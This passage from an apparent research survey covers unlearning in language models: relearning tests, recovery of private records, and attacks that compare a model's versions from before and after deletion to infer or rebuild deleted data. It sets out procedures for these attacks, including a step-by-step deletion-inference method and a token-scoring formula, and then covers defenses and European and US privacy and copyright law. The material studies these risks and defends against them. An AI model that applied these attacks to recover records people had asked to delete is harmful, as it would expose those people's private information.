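In a relearning test, researchers train an unlearned model further and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. A model that never had the knowledge should take about as long to learn it as it would any new subject. If the knowledge returns much sooner, the model probably still had it in some form.

If a researcher retrains an unlearned model on the removed facts and then tests it on the same facts, a good score is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the model may have learned the facts from the retraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They divided the facts that a method was supposed to remove into two groups, chosen so that nobody could work out the second from the first. They then retrained the unlearned model on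 the first group only and tested it on the second, so any improvement had to come from information that remained in the weights. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

Birthdays are a convenient example because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help to infer another's. They can also be used to check whether the test works. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a companion post, describes an experiment in which the researchers trained birthdays into some layers of a model and then applied gradient ascent only to the other layers. The layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged, so the information was certainly still in the model, and the test recovered it.

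Slow relearning is harder to interpret. The same post points out that developers might make a model difficult to fine-tune on anything, in which case it would relearn slowly even if it still contained every fact. This is less of a problem for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, because they were trained in the ordinary way, without the documents.

Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some tests put so much new information into a model that it learns the subject again. They also found that results varied a lot from task to task. The objection about relearning applies to tests that train a model on the same material they later test. It might apply to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), in which a model unlearned with NPO readily recovered its biosecurity knowledge after training on samples from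 the forget set. It is much weaker against Deeb and Roger's design, which leaves the tested facts out of the training.

For data removal, the right comparison is a retrained model that gets the same further training. If the forget set shares many facts with the retain set, both models may relearn quickly, which would not count as a failure to remove the data. For knowledge removal, quick relearning is a failure even if the retrained model relearns just as quickly.

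### Imitating a model that never knew

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when an unlearning method matches a retrained model's outputs almost perfectly. They took a model that had learned some unwanted material and trained it to imitate a second model that had never seen the material. The two then behaved alike, so the measured distance between their outputs would have been small. But the imitator quickly recovered the unwanted ability with a small amount of further training.

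They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the outputs of an unlearned model. The new model behaved much like the unlearned one, but it did not relearn the unwanted material quickly.

The results differed because the models started from different weights. The imitator's weights already contained the ability, so it could match the required outputs by suppressing that ability. The student started from scratch and learned only from outputs in which the ability hardly appeared, so it had little opportunity to acquire whatever remained hidden in the teacher's weights.

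This explains how a model can score well on similarity to a retrained model and still fail at knowledge removal, even when the retrained model is the right standard. A certificate of removal with ε and δ close to zero still holds after further training of the unlearned model, but similar outputs on a set of test questions don't guarantee that the two models will stay similar after further training.

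Training a new student model from scratch on the teacher's outputs uses much of the computation that unlearning was supposed to save. It also does not establish that the data has been removed, because the teacher trained on the forget set and its outputs may still reflect that. Someone who had withdrawn a document might reasonably object that its influence had passed to another model.

### Private records and general knowledge

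Most of these experiments concern general knowledge or invented biographies. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues against assuming that the results apply to private information, such as a person's phone number, because private records don't support one another the way facts about hacking do.

One study trained a model on 6,400 questions and answers about 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. It then tried to remove some of the records with five methods. A kind of test that had recovered general knowledge in an earlier study recovered very little here. But the methods didn't reliably erase even these arbitrary facts. After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, yet an auditor with full access to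 the model could still recover up to 97% of the postcodes.

When a model forgets a general fact, it tends to forget related facts too. Chen and colleagues also found that forgetting spread differently among private records in the Enron emails. They removed some records and checked which others the model forgot. This had almost no correlation with whether the two people had written to each other (−0.04). The best predictor was whether training on the two records would change the model's weights in similar directions (a correlation of 0.73). Forgetting therefore spread between records that a person would see no reason to connect.

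Across 19 methods, the original answer was significantly harder to recover after those that only discouraged it than after those that taught a replacement, such as "I don't know". Most methods changed mainly the final layers and left the private information in earlier ones. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that some models compute an answer and then suppress it.

### When the forget set doesn't match what the model knows

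People who ask for the removal of their data usually can't see what a model has learned about them. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the resulting mistakes in removal requests, using 20 of the fictitious authors in TOFU. The model had learned ten facts about each author. The removal request listed five of these and left out the other five. In one version, it also listed five facts that the model had never learned. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

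| Facts | Before | Request lists only learned facts | Request also lists unlearned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and listed | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors, to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Removing five facts about an author had almost no specific effect on the other five facts about that author. The model gave those five a lower probability afterward, but the drop was hardly larger than for facts about unrelated authors, so it was mostly general damage. That is a reasonable outcome for data removal, since nobody had listed those facts, but it would not satisfy a person who wanted the model to know nothing about her.

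Unlearning gave worse results when the list of facts to forget included some that the model had never learned. The listed facts became only slightly less likely, while the probability of facts about other authors fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658. Gradient ascent changes the weights even when there is nothing to forget, and those changes damage whatever else depends on the same weights. Listing everything that the model might know, as a precaution, could therefore do more harm than good.

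Kim, Lee and colleagues propose building the forget set from the model's own answers. The operator repeatedly asks the model about a person, keeps the statements it makes consistently, and turns them into questions for unlearning. On several measures, this came closer to the results of a perfectly matched request, without access to the training data. The list can include errors that the model repeats, and it omits anything the questions didn't bring out. It also doesn't show which documents the model learned a fact from, so an operator can use it as a starting point for removing knowledge but not to decide whose data to remove.

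## Comparisons before and after unlearning that reveal what was removed

Even a perfect deletion can reveal the deleted record to someone who sees the results from before and after it. Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of ten employees, which is 50,000. One employee withdraws her figure, and the firm publishes a new average of 48,000 for the other nine. Nobody can work out her salary from either average alone, but anyone with both can. The ten salaries add up to 500,000 and the remaining nine add up to 432,000, so she earns 68,000. The deletion still meets the standard for exact unlearning, because the new average is what it would have been if she had never taken part.

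*Deletion inference* means working out that a particular record was deleted, and *deletion reconstruction* means recovering its contents. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) attributes these threats mainly to having two versions of the model, one from before unlearning and one from after. A certificate of removal doesn't protect against them, because it covers only the unlearned version.

### Reconstructing a record from a linear model

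Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, carried out this kind of subtraction on linear regression. The operator trains on everybody's data and gets the weights β⁺, then retrains from scratch without one person and gets β⁻. If *x* is that person's list of features,

*C*(β⁺ − β⁻) = α*x*

Here *C* is a matrix describing how the features vary together in the training data, and α is a single number. The equation means that deleting one record can shift the weights in only one direction, which depends on the record's features. Most linear models include a constant feature that is 1 for everybody, so the attacker can remove α by dividing by that feature's entry. If *C*(β⁺ − β⁻) is (32, 84, 2) for years of schooling, age and the constant, dividing by 2 gives 16 years of schooling and an age of 42.

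The attacker can't compute *C* without the private data, but can estimate it from a public sample of similar people. With this estimate, the attack achieved near-perfect reconstruction on income data from an American census survey. A strong membership inference attack on a single linear model did hardly better than guessing, so the deletion created most of the risk. That risk varies from person to person because α is proportional to the retrained model's error on the deleted person's record. If the retrained model predicts her income perfectly without her data, the weights don't change and the attacker has no difference to use.

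For other models, Bertran and colleagues reversed the Newton step that Guo and colleagues use for certified removal. The attacker uses the change in the weights to calculate the deleted example's gradient, which reveals the example. With simple image classifiers, this produced pictures that closely resembled the deleted ones. The attack was less exact for models that classify people by income level, and against one type of these models it did about as well as a crude alternative that picks the public record whose prediction changed most.

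These attacks require the model's weights from before and after a single deletion. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) used the weights to recover the features of deleted examples, but needed only the two models' outputs to recover their labels.

### Detecting a deletion in a classifier

Sometimes the attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether the operator deleted it. That can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the training data also learns his diagnosis. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, showed how to find out from the outputs alone:

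1. The attacker trains imitations of the model on similar data, then retrains them without particular records.
2. The attacker runs each deleted record through the imitation from before and after its deletion, and saves the probabilities that both versions give for every category. The attacker does the same with records that neither version trained on.
3. The attacker trains a small classifier to tell these two cases apart.
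4. The attacker runs the target record through both versions of the real model and passes the results to this classifier.

The table gives the probability that the attack ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the training data. Guessing would score 0.5. In every case, the operator had retrained the model from scratch.

| Model | Data | One version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Incomes | 0.50 | 0.88 |
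| Logistic regression | Insta-NY, a dataset with nine categories | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| DenseNet, a neural network | Photographs | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Small neural network | Handwritten digits | 0.50 | 0.51 |

An attack on a single version works best when the model has memorized its training data. Comparing the versions before and after unlearning worked even on a decision tree that was almost as accurate on new records as on its training data, perhaps because deleting one record can change how the tree branches. The comparison failed on the digits. These were small models trained on about 5,000 records each, so each record affected them much more than it would affect a large model. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same attack to GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and reports that it still performed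 well.

Deleting some people's data can also expose others whose data remains in the training set. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) notes that users who request a deletion usually have access to the model before and after, and can compare the two to infer whose data remains. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a small effect in their experiments, with scores below 0.6 for the remaining records. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five newer unlearning algorithms on six datasets and also found additional risk for the retain set.

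### Extracting deleted text from two language models

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to language models and tried to recover the deleted text itself. They fine-tuned a model on a collection of documents, then started again from the original pre-trained weights and fine-tuned on the same collection with 10% removed. This is exact unlearning with respect to the fine-tuning data.

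The attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage and wants the rest. For each possible next token *t*, let *p*_old(*t*) be its probability in the old version and *p*_new(*t*) its probability in the retrained one. The attacker gives the token the score

log *p*_new(*t*) + *w* [log *p*_old(*t*) − log *p*_new(*t*)]

With *w* = 1, the score is just the old version's prediction. With a larger *w*, the score exaggerates whatever changed between the versions. Both versions were trained on English and on the retained documents, so what they learned from these mostly cancels out in the brackets. The remaining difference comes largely from the deleted text.

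Suppose a deleted medical record says that a patient has psoriasis. Given the opening of the record, the old version assigns "asthma" a probability of 0.30 and "psoriasis" 0.25, so its most likely answer is wrong. The retrained version assigns them 0.30 and 0.05. With *w* = 2, the score ranks tokens by *p*_old²/*p*_new, which is 0.30 for asthma and 1.25 for psoriasis. The attacker now gets the right diagnosis, though neither version ranks it first. Because this ratio can also be large for tokens that make no sense, the attacker ignores any token with an extremely low probability under the old version.

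The table shows how many deleted passages the attack completed exactly. The attacker had the question for each TOFU item and the first half of each passage in the other collections. Phi-1.5 is a small Microsoft model.

| Deleted text | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles from MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles from MUSE | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
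| TOFU's invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU's invented authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| General biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| General biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

In a further test on 1,000 artificial patient records, the attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth or date of visit. The attack recovered 14% of the deleted records using only the model from before unlearning, and 21% using the models from both before and after.

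The retrained version alone leaked almost nothing, so exact unlearning worked as intended. Much of the leak came from the old version, which an attacker could have used before anyone requested a deletion. For Llama and the news articles, the old version accounted for 38.4 of the 43.8 percentage points. Comparing the two versions helped most when the old version had only partly memorized a passage, and helped less as the number of training passes grew.

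The attacker must also have both versions of the model, or have saved the old one's token probabilities for the passage, and must know part of the text. In these experiments, the two versions differed in little except the forget set, which was a tenth of a small collection. A single page in a commercial model's pretraining data would have a much smaller effect, and developers usually change many other things between releases. The published version of the paper, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, makes a narrower claim, focused on deployments that expose the token probabilities of both versions.

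### Traces in a single model

An attacker who has only the unlearned model may still detect that something is missing from it. This would show that the unlearning was imperfect, which a successful comparison of the versions before and after unlearning does not necessarily show. A retrained model has no traces of unlearning, so a test that finds such traces can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one. A certificate with small ε and δ would rule out such a test.

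In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognize language models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU or NPO. The classifiers were over 90% accurate even on questions unrelated to the removed subject, and larger models were easier to detect. But detection depended heavily on the unlearning method and the attacker's access to the model. According to a summary of the experiments on Papernotes, models unlearned with NPO were easy to recognize from their written answers. After RMU, answers to unrelated questions identified a 34-billion-parameter model 96% of the time but a 7-billion-parameter one only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Detecting RMU in small models required access to their internal activations. The attacker also needs known examples of unlearned models to train the classifier.

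*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker can tell what a model has unlearned, rather than only that it has unlearned something. After Llama 2 7B unlearned a single question and answer, the attacker tried to pick out the question from five candidates. GPT-4, which saw only the model's answers, was right 22.5% of the time, against 20% for guessing. An attack that used the model's weights was right 99% of the time. Unlearning had changed only a small set of added parameters, so the attack checked which question would change those parameters most relative to the rest. When it instead measured the size of the change across all parameters, accuracy was at most 40.5%. The 99% therefore depends on an attacker who can tell the added parameters from the original ones.

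Some unlearned models make it much easier to identify what was removed because they refuse questions about it. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about the patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the link.

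An attacker can find out what a model was made to forget by looking for unusual refusals. One attack split questions that the operator had not removed into names and patterns, such as "Where was … born?", and then put different names into the patterns. It concentrated on names and patterns that had already produced unusual refusals. The TOFU benchmark allows 804,138 combinations, but 5,000 queries were enough to identify the forgotten author every time. Across three benchmarks, the attack always found the right name and recovered 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, using only the model's written answers. However, 32% to 42% of the questions it reconstructed weren't in the forget set, so an attacker would also draw some false conclusions.

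Good scores for forgetting didn't predict safety. In one benchmark, models unlearned with NPO revealed none of the forgotten answers by the usual measure of shared wording, but Au and colleagues still recovered 96% of the questions. The attack works only if the attacker knows many of the retained questions and the forgotten name appears in them.

### What requests and forget sets disclose

People can reveal information by requesting its removal, before any unlearning happens. To have her phone number removed, the woman has to tell the operator the number and probably where it appears, which gives the operator a record linking her name to something she wants forgotten. Search engines had a similar problem earlier. Over five years, Google received nearly 3.2 million requests to remove web addresses from its results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders could discover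 some of the removed addresses when different regions applied different rules, since they could compare results between regions instead of between dates.

More people than the operator intended may also see the forget set. Most unlearning methods for language models train on it, so somebody has to collect the sensitive documents and handle them again. *Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only an anchor, such as a person's name. The method inserts the name into artificial prompts and trains the model so that its internal state near the name resembles its state when it refuses or expresses uncertainty. A frozen copy of the model helps keep its behavior on other prompts the same.

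The operator of such a system never has to see the original documents, so a request discloses less. But the person still has to give a name, and training the model to be uncertain about one name might produce the pattern that Au and colleagues searched for. They successfully attacked LUNAR, which also moves a model's activations towards those associated with not knowing an answer. Because the system never uses the listed documents, it can't show that their influence is gone, so it is closer to output suppression than to data removal. Kim, Lee and colleagues' idea of building the forget set from the model's own answers has a different drawback, because it leaves the operator with a file of everything the model consistently says about a person.

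Operators sometimes have to share what they removed so that others can remove it too. LAION, which publishes lists of links to images for training, removed links to suspected child sexual abuse material from one of its datasets. Anyone with a copy of the old dataset can compare it with the new one, and LAION encourages this to clean up other datasets derived from it. LAION considers the comparison safe because it removed tens of millions of harmless links at the same time. The harmless links hide the suspected ones from casual readers, but the comparison still narrows the search from more than 5.5 billion links to tens of millions.

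### Private records and dangerous subjects

When someone asks to have a private record removed, disclosure can defeat the purpose of the request. A woman whose phone number was one of millions of details in a model may draw attention to it by having it removed. If the number leaks as a result, she is worse off than if she had done nothing. Even revealing that a deletion took place can be harmful, as with the patient whose record was in a disease model. Disclosure is less of a risk for the novelist, since anyone can buy the novel, though comparing two versions of a model might still make the text easier to copy.

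For knowledge about pathogens, the same traces matter much less. A developer that has removed dangerous virology will often announce it, so a classifier that detects the removal reveals little. Someone who wants the knowledge also has mostly no reason to compare the two versions, because they can ask the old one directly. Wu, Pang and colleagues report results under the name WMDP, but the texts they recovered came from its collection of general biology papers, so their experiment doesn't show how well the attack works on hazardous text.

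The forget set is the greater risk here. To restore removed knowledge through the prompt, an attacker has to know which paper to paste in, and a carefully chosen forget set is a list of such papers. If experts select the papers more precisely, the model keeps more harmless biology, but the list becomes more useful to an attacker. Traces could become a concern for the same reason if they were detailed enough. For instance, a model that answered questions about every virus except one would reveal which virus its developer worried about most. Au and colleagues tested only synthetic benchmarks, so it is unknown whether their search could find this kind of gap. Removing a broad topic would reveal less than removing a few selected facts, but it would also remove more legitimate knowledge.

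### Defenses and their costs

An operator can reveal less about each person by processing several deletions together. If two of the ten employees withdraw and the average of the other eight is 47,000, an outsider learns only that the two earn 124,000 between them, though each of the two can still subtract her own salary to work out the other's. In one of the experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the attack's score fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when the operator deleted 0.2% of the records at once. However, the model keeps using a person's data until enough other requests arrive. Sharded training also weakened the attack, presumably because averaging the shards' predictions dilutes the deleted record's influence.

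Adding unrelated training data offers little protection against the attack. Wu, Pang and colleagues added up to ten times as much of it as there was deleted text, which more than doubled the resources needed for retraining, but the attack recovered only slightly less.

Noise can be an effective defense if the operator adds it in the right place. Training both versions of a logistic regression model with differential privacy at ε = 4.64 reduced the attack's score from about 0.97 to about 0.51, but also lowered the model's accuracy somewhat. In the language model experiments, enough noise to cancel most of the benefit of having both versions left the model barely better on the retained documents than before fine-tuning. The noise in Guo and colleagues' certified removal doesn't prevent the attack, because both versions contain the same noise and it cancels out when an attacker subtracts one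 set of weights from the other. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, gave the best balance between accuracy and privacy for the people whose data remains.

The operator can also reveal less about each prediction. When the classifiers gave only their chosen category, without probabilities, the attack did about as well as guessing. But users then can't tell how confident the model is, and an attacker may be able to estimate the hidden probabilities from many queries. Giving only the top category's probability hardly helped, and the attack still scored around 0.95. Hiding probabilities also doesn't stop an attacker from searching for unusual refusals, which requires only the model's text. If the model declined to give anyone's phone number, its refusals wouldn't single out the woman who complained.

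The most direct defense against comparisons is to withhold the old version of the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch the old version off, although users may have saved its answers. A developer that has released the weights can't recall them, so anyone who kept a copy can compare it with each later release. Withholding the old version also makes deletion harder to verify. The audit that Tiwary and colleagues propose, for instance, requires both versions. An auditor who can compare them to confirm that a record is gone could also use the comparison to help recover it, so the operator has to trust the auditor.

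## What data protection and copyright law require of a trained model

Operators can choose whether to withhold an old model or filter its answers, unless a law or a court decides for them. Statutes and court orders rarely mention unlearning. They require somebody to erase data, stop making copies or, occasionally, destroy a model, and mostly don't specify how. Some of these rules depend on the data that went into a model's training, whose influence data removal aims to undo. Other rules depend on what somebody can still get out of the model, which a developer may be able to change without undoing that influence.

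### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) sets out the right to erasure. A person can require a controller, the company or public body that decides how to use personal data, to erase data "concerning him or her" without undue delay if one of six grounds applies. For instance, the controller may no longer need the data, the controller may have used it unlawfully, or the person may have withdrawn consent, leaving the controller with no legal basis for keeping the data.

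The right to erasure doesn't apply where using the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It also doesn't apply to archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, but only if erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it. A university might argue that removing thousands of records would ruin a study based on a trained model, but it would struggle to make that argument about one phone number.

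Article 17 of the GDPR covers data about a person, whoever published it. If a woman asks for her phone number to be erased, a forget set containing only pages she wrote would be too small. For facts about one person, the right is therefore closer to removing knowledge than to removing listed documents. Controllers that have made the data public must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others using the data about the request. The duty to erase has no such qualification.

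Bogen and colleagues say it is still very much open to debate whether erasing a record also means changing a model trained on it, though researchers often assume that it does. They consider it extreme to read Article 17 as requiring a company to delete a whole model because one person has asked for erasure.

### De-listing without deletion

Under European law, search engines can already meet some removal requests without full deletion. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's highest court ruled that when someone is entitled to have links removed from the results for their name, Google must remove them from its versions for EU countries but need not do so worldwide. The web page stays online, and a search for other words can still find it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, treats such requests as an application of Article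 17. Its *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019) explain how each of the article's grounds and exceptions applies to de-listing.

The Google ruling concerned only search results, so it doesn't establish that a filter would be enough for a model. De-listing suppresses output, and a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out the woman's number looks similar. But a search engine links to a page that someone else publishes and may be entitled to keep online. If a model has memorized the number, the operator holds it directly, and no separate publisher's rights are at stake in that copy.

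### Whether a model contains personal data

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the view that language models store no personal data. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) explains that a model splits text into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's parameters represent how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. The EU court's earlier cases on personal data concerned items such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular device or car and so to a person. In the authority's view, neither tokens nor the relationships between them point to a person in this way.

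HmbBfDI accepted that attackers can make some models reproduce training data. It doubted that this mattered legally, because such attacks require expertise, time and access to the original training data, and might be illegal in Germany. On this view, a person can ask for her data to be erased from a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not from the model.

The argument from tokens is weak because a phone number stored as ten separate digits is still the woman's number if the system reliably puts them back in order. The argument about effort is better, but it depends on the model and on who is looking for the number. An attacker may need the training data to tell a memorized number from an invented one, while the woman already knows her own.

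The EDPB disagreed with Hamburg five months later. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model's parameters may "absorb" personal data and retain the original information in mathematical form. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody will either extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities decide case by case and have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The board sets no numerical threshold.

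This test concerns what the model contains, and it can give the opposite result to a test for data removal. If the model was trained on a page with the woman's number but nobody can extract the number, the model may pass with respect to her, although the page influenced its parameters. Even perfect removal of that page, however, may leave her number in the model if another page also contains it. A certificate of removal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a model is anonymous.

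A filter could keep the number from people who use the model through a company's website, but not from anyone who has downloaded the parameters and can run the model without the filter. The same model might therefore pass when hosted but fail when released.

Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, has since moved towards the EDPB's position. In *AI hot mess*, law scholar Paulina Jo Pesch reports that the authority abandoned its 2024 view on the spot at a court hearing in Cologne on May 22, 2025, about Meta's plan to train on its users' posts. Pesch relies on two people who attended, one of them involved on the side suing Meta. The authority describes the change more mildly in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, writing that the EDPB's opinion, which it helped to draft, replaces its earlier paper.

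### What regulators ask operators to do

The EDPB mentions unlearning mainly as an extra safeguard. A company that trains on personal data without consent often relies on its "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned, and safeguards can tip the balance in its favor. The EDPB suggests, for example, letting people report that a model recites their data, with enough detail for the company to reproduce the problem and assess unlearning techniques. For models already in use, it lists output filters and later training that attempts to "remove or suppress" personal data. It expresses no preference between removing and suppressing. It warns that these safeguards are additional to what the GDPR already requires, so a company can't offer a filter in place of an erasure it legally owes.

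If a company trained a model unlawfully, the authorities can order it to erase the affected part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The order has to be proportionate, and an authority may consider how serious the violation was, how much personal data it involved, what a remedy would cost and whether the company could retrain the model instead.

Yet a company that trained a model unlawfully can keep using it by making it anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, so the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. An authority could still punish the training itself, but the company could continue to benefit from the data through the model.

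France's data protection authority, the CNIL, expects developers of generative models to query them for memorized personal data, according to *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land. When people exercise their rights, the usual remedy is to retrain the model. A developer can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once, then give users the new version and require them by contract to stop using the old one. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer should use robust filters or other controls on the output, so a request for erasure can lead to output suppression instead of retraining.

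The CNIL also prefers general rules against generating personal data to lists of blocked items. This fits the finding that a refusal about one particular person can reveal who asked to be forgotten. But its guidance doesn't assume that erasure is always possible. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* gives an example in which people agree to the use of their data after learning that nobody will be able to erase it from the model. The organization then doesn't have to keep identifying details just so that these people can withdraw their consent later.

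Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) now accepts that models may contain personal data but still focuses on the systems around them. In October 2025 it finished examining LLMoin, a text assistant for public officials. It reports that the operator handles objections, corrections and erasure requests with a list of blocked content and a step that sorts incoming requests by purpose. The authority found the safeguards against extracting personal data from the model sufficient, given that only a limited group of officials uses LLMoin.

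Hamburg's university hospital used several million patient records, with names and similar details replaced by codes, to train a model that drafts doctors' letters. The data protection authority still has to establish how the hospital protects patients against extraction of their data from the model. The hospital could omit these protections only if the model turned out to be anonymous.

Pesch notes that Meta users' objections apply only to future training. The company can leave out their posts next time, but a model already trained on them doesn't change. The Cologne court allowed the training in May 2025, and a second German court rejected another urgent application that August because it saw no urgency.

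Guidance on erasure is still developing, and enforcement has had setbacks. Germany's federal data protection authority held a consultation that asked, among other things, how people's rights to access, correction and erasure could be guaranteed in language models. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), a presentation by two of the authority's officials, covers 30 responses, more than half of them from business. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the decision was set aside after a court challenge, as Xu and colleagues report.

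### California's definition of personal information

Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that can output personal information. Hamburg's argument that a model contains only token relationships would fail under this wording.

The Act gives consumers a right to have a business delete personal information that it collected from them. Unlike the European right, this doesn't cover information the business got elsewhere, such as the woman's phone number if a developer copied it from a public web page. The Act also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information. The right would apply more clearly to a chatbot company that trained on a customer's private conversations.

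The amendment doesn't specify how a business should delete information from a model. Retraining without every source of the information would be the safest way to comply. A business might argue that a system with an effective filter is no longer capable of outputting the information, since the definition refers to AI systems rather than parameters alone. A customer could reply that the filter only hides the information and doesn't delete it.

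### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken the most direct approach. Everalbum, a photo storage company, used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the improperly kept photos and any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with users' facial data. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

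These orders depend on how a model was built. Their purpose is to stop a company from keeping a product that it built with data it had no right to use. It doesn't matter whether anyone can extract a face or a child's weight from the model, and making the model anonymous doesn't help the company, although it might under the EDPB's opinion.

Unlearning may not satisfy an order to destroy models developed with forbidden data. If a company trains a model on forbidden photos and then applies a certified removal method, the photos still played a part in the model's development. A new model trained only on lawful data would comply. With the sharded training of Bourtoule and colleagues, many of the small models would never have used the forbidden photos, so a company could reasonably ask to keep those and destroy the rest.

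Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on the limits of the remedy. Their models were also far smaller than modern language models. The orders show that the FTC can get a model destroyed, but it is unclear what a court would do if a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train had been trained on a few unlawful records.

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

Copyright infringement depends on whether somebody has made or dealt in a copy. On November 11, 2025, a court in Munich ruled that a language model can itself contain a copy. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that two versions of the model behind ChatGPT, 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics in reproducible form. It made no difference that the model stored the lyrics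 as probability values instead of readable text, because users could retrieve them.

The probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the memorized lyrics mattered to the court's reasoning. They were often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. A model that gives each of a verse's 100 tokens a probability of 0.99 produces the full verse about 37% of the time, whereas at 0.5 per token it would almost never do so.

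The Munich Regional Court rejected OpenAI's argument that its conduct was covered by a copyright exception for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large collections. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling training data, but not the training itself. Hogan Lovells puts more weight on the copies that remain in the model, which no longer serve any analysis. If a developer removes memorized lyrics after training, that might solve the problem under Hogan Lovells's reading, but under Meese's the training could still have been unlawful.

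The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also held the company liable for damages, with the amount to be decided later. A filter could prevent ChatGPT from outputting the lyrics, but it would leave the copy in the parameters. Moving the servers abroad might satisfy the order on storage without changing the model, but OpenAI would still have to prevent the model from reproducing the lyrics for users in Germany.

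Data removal might not be enough either, since a model can still reproduce a passage after a developer deletes exact copies of it from the training data. The developer would also have to find altered copies and long quotations of the lyrics, but it wouldn't have to erase everything the model had learned from them. A model that had learned something about rhyme from the songs but could no longer reproduce their words would not contain the kind of copy the court objected to.

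### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty accused Stability of using its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claims about training and outputs before the judgment. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy" that somebody else made.

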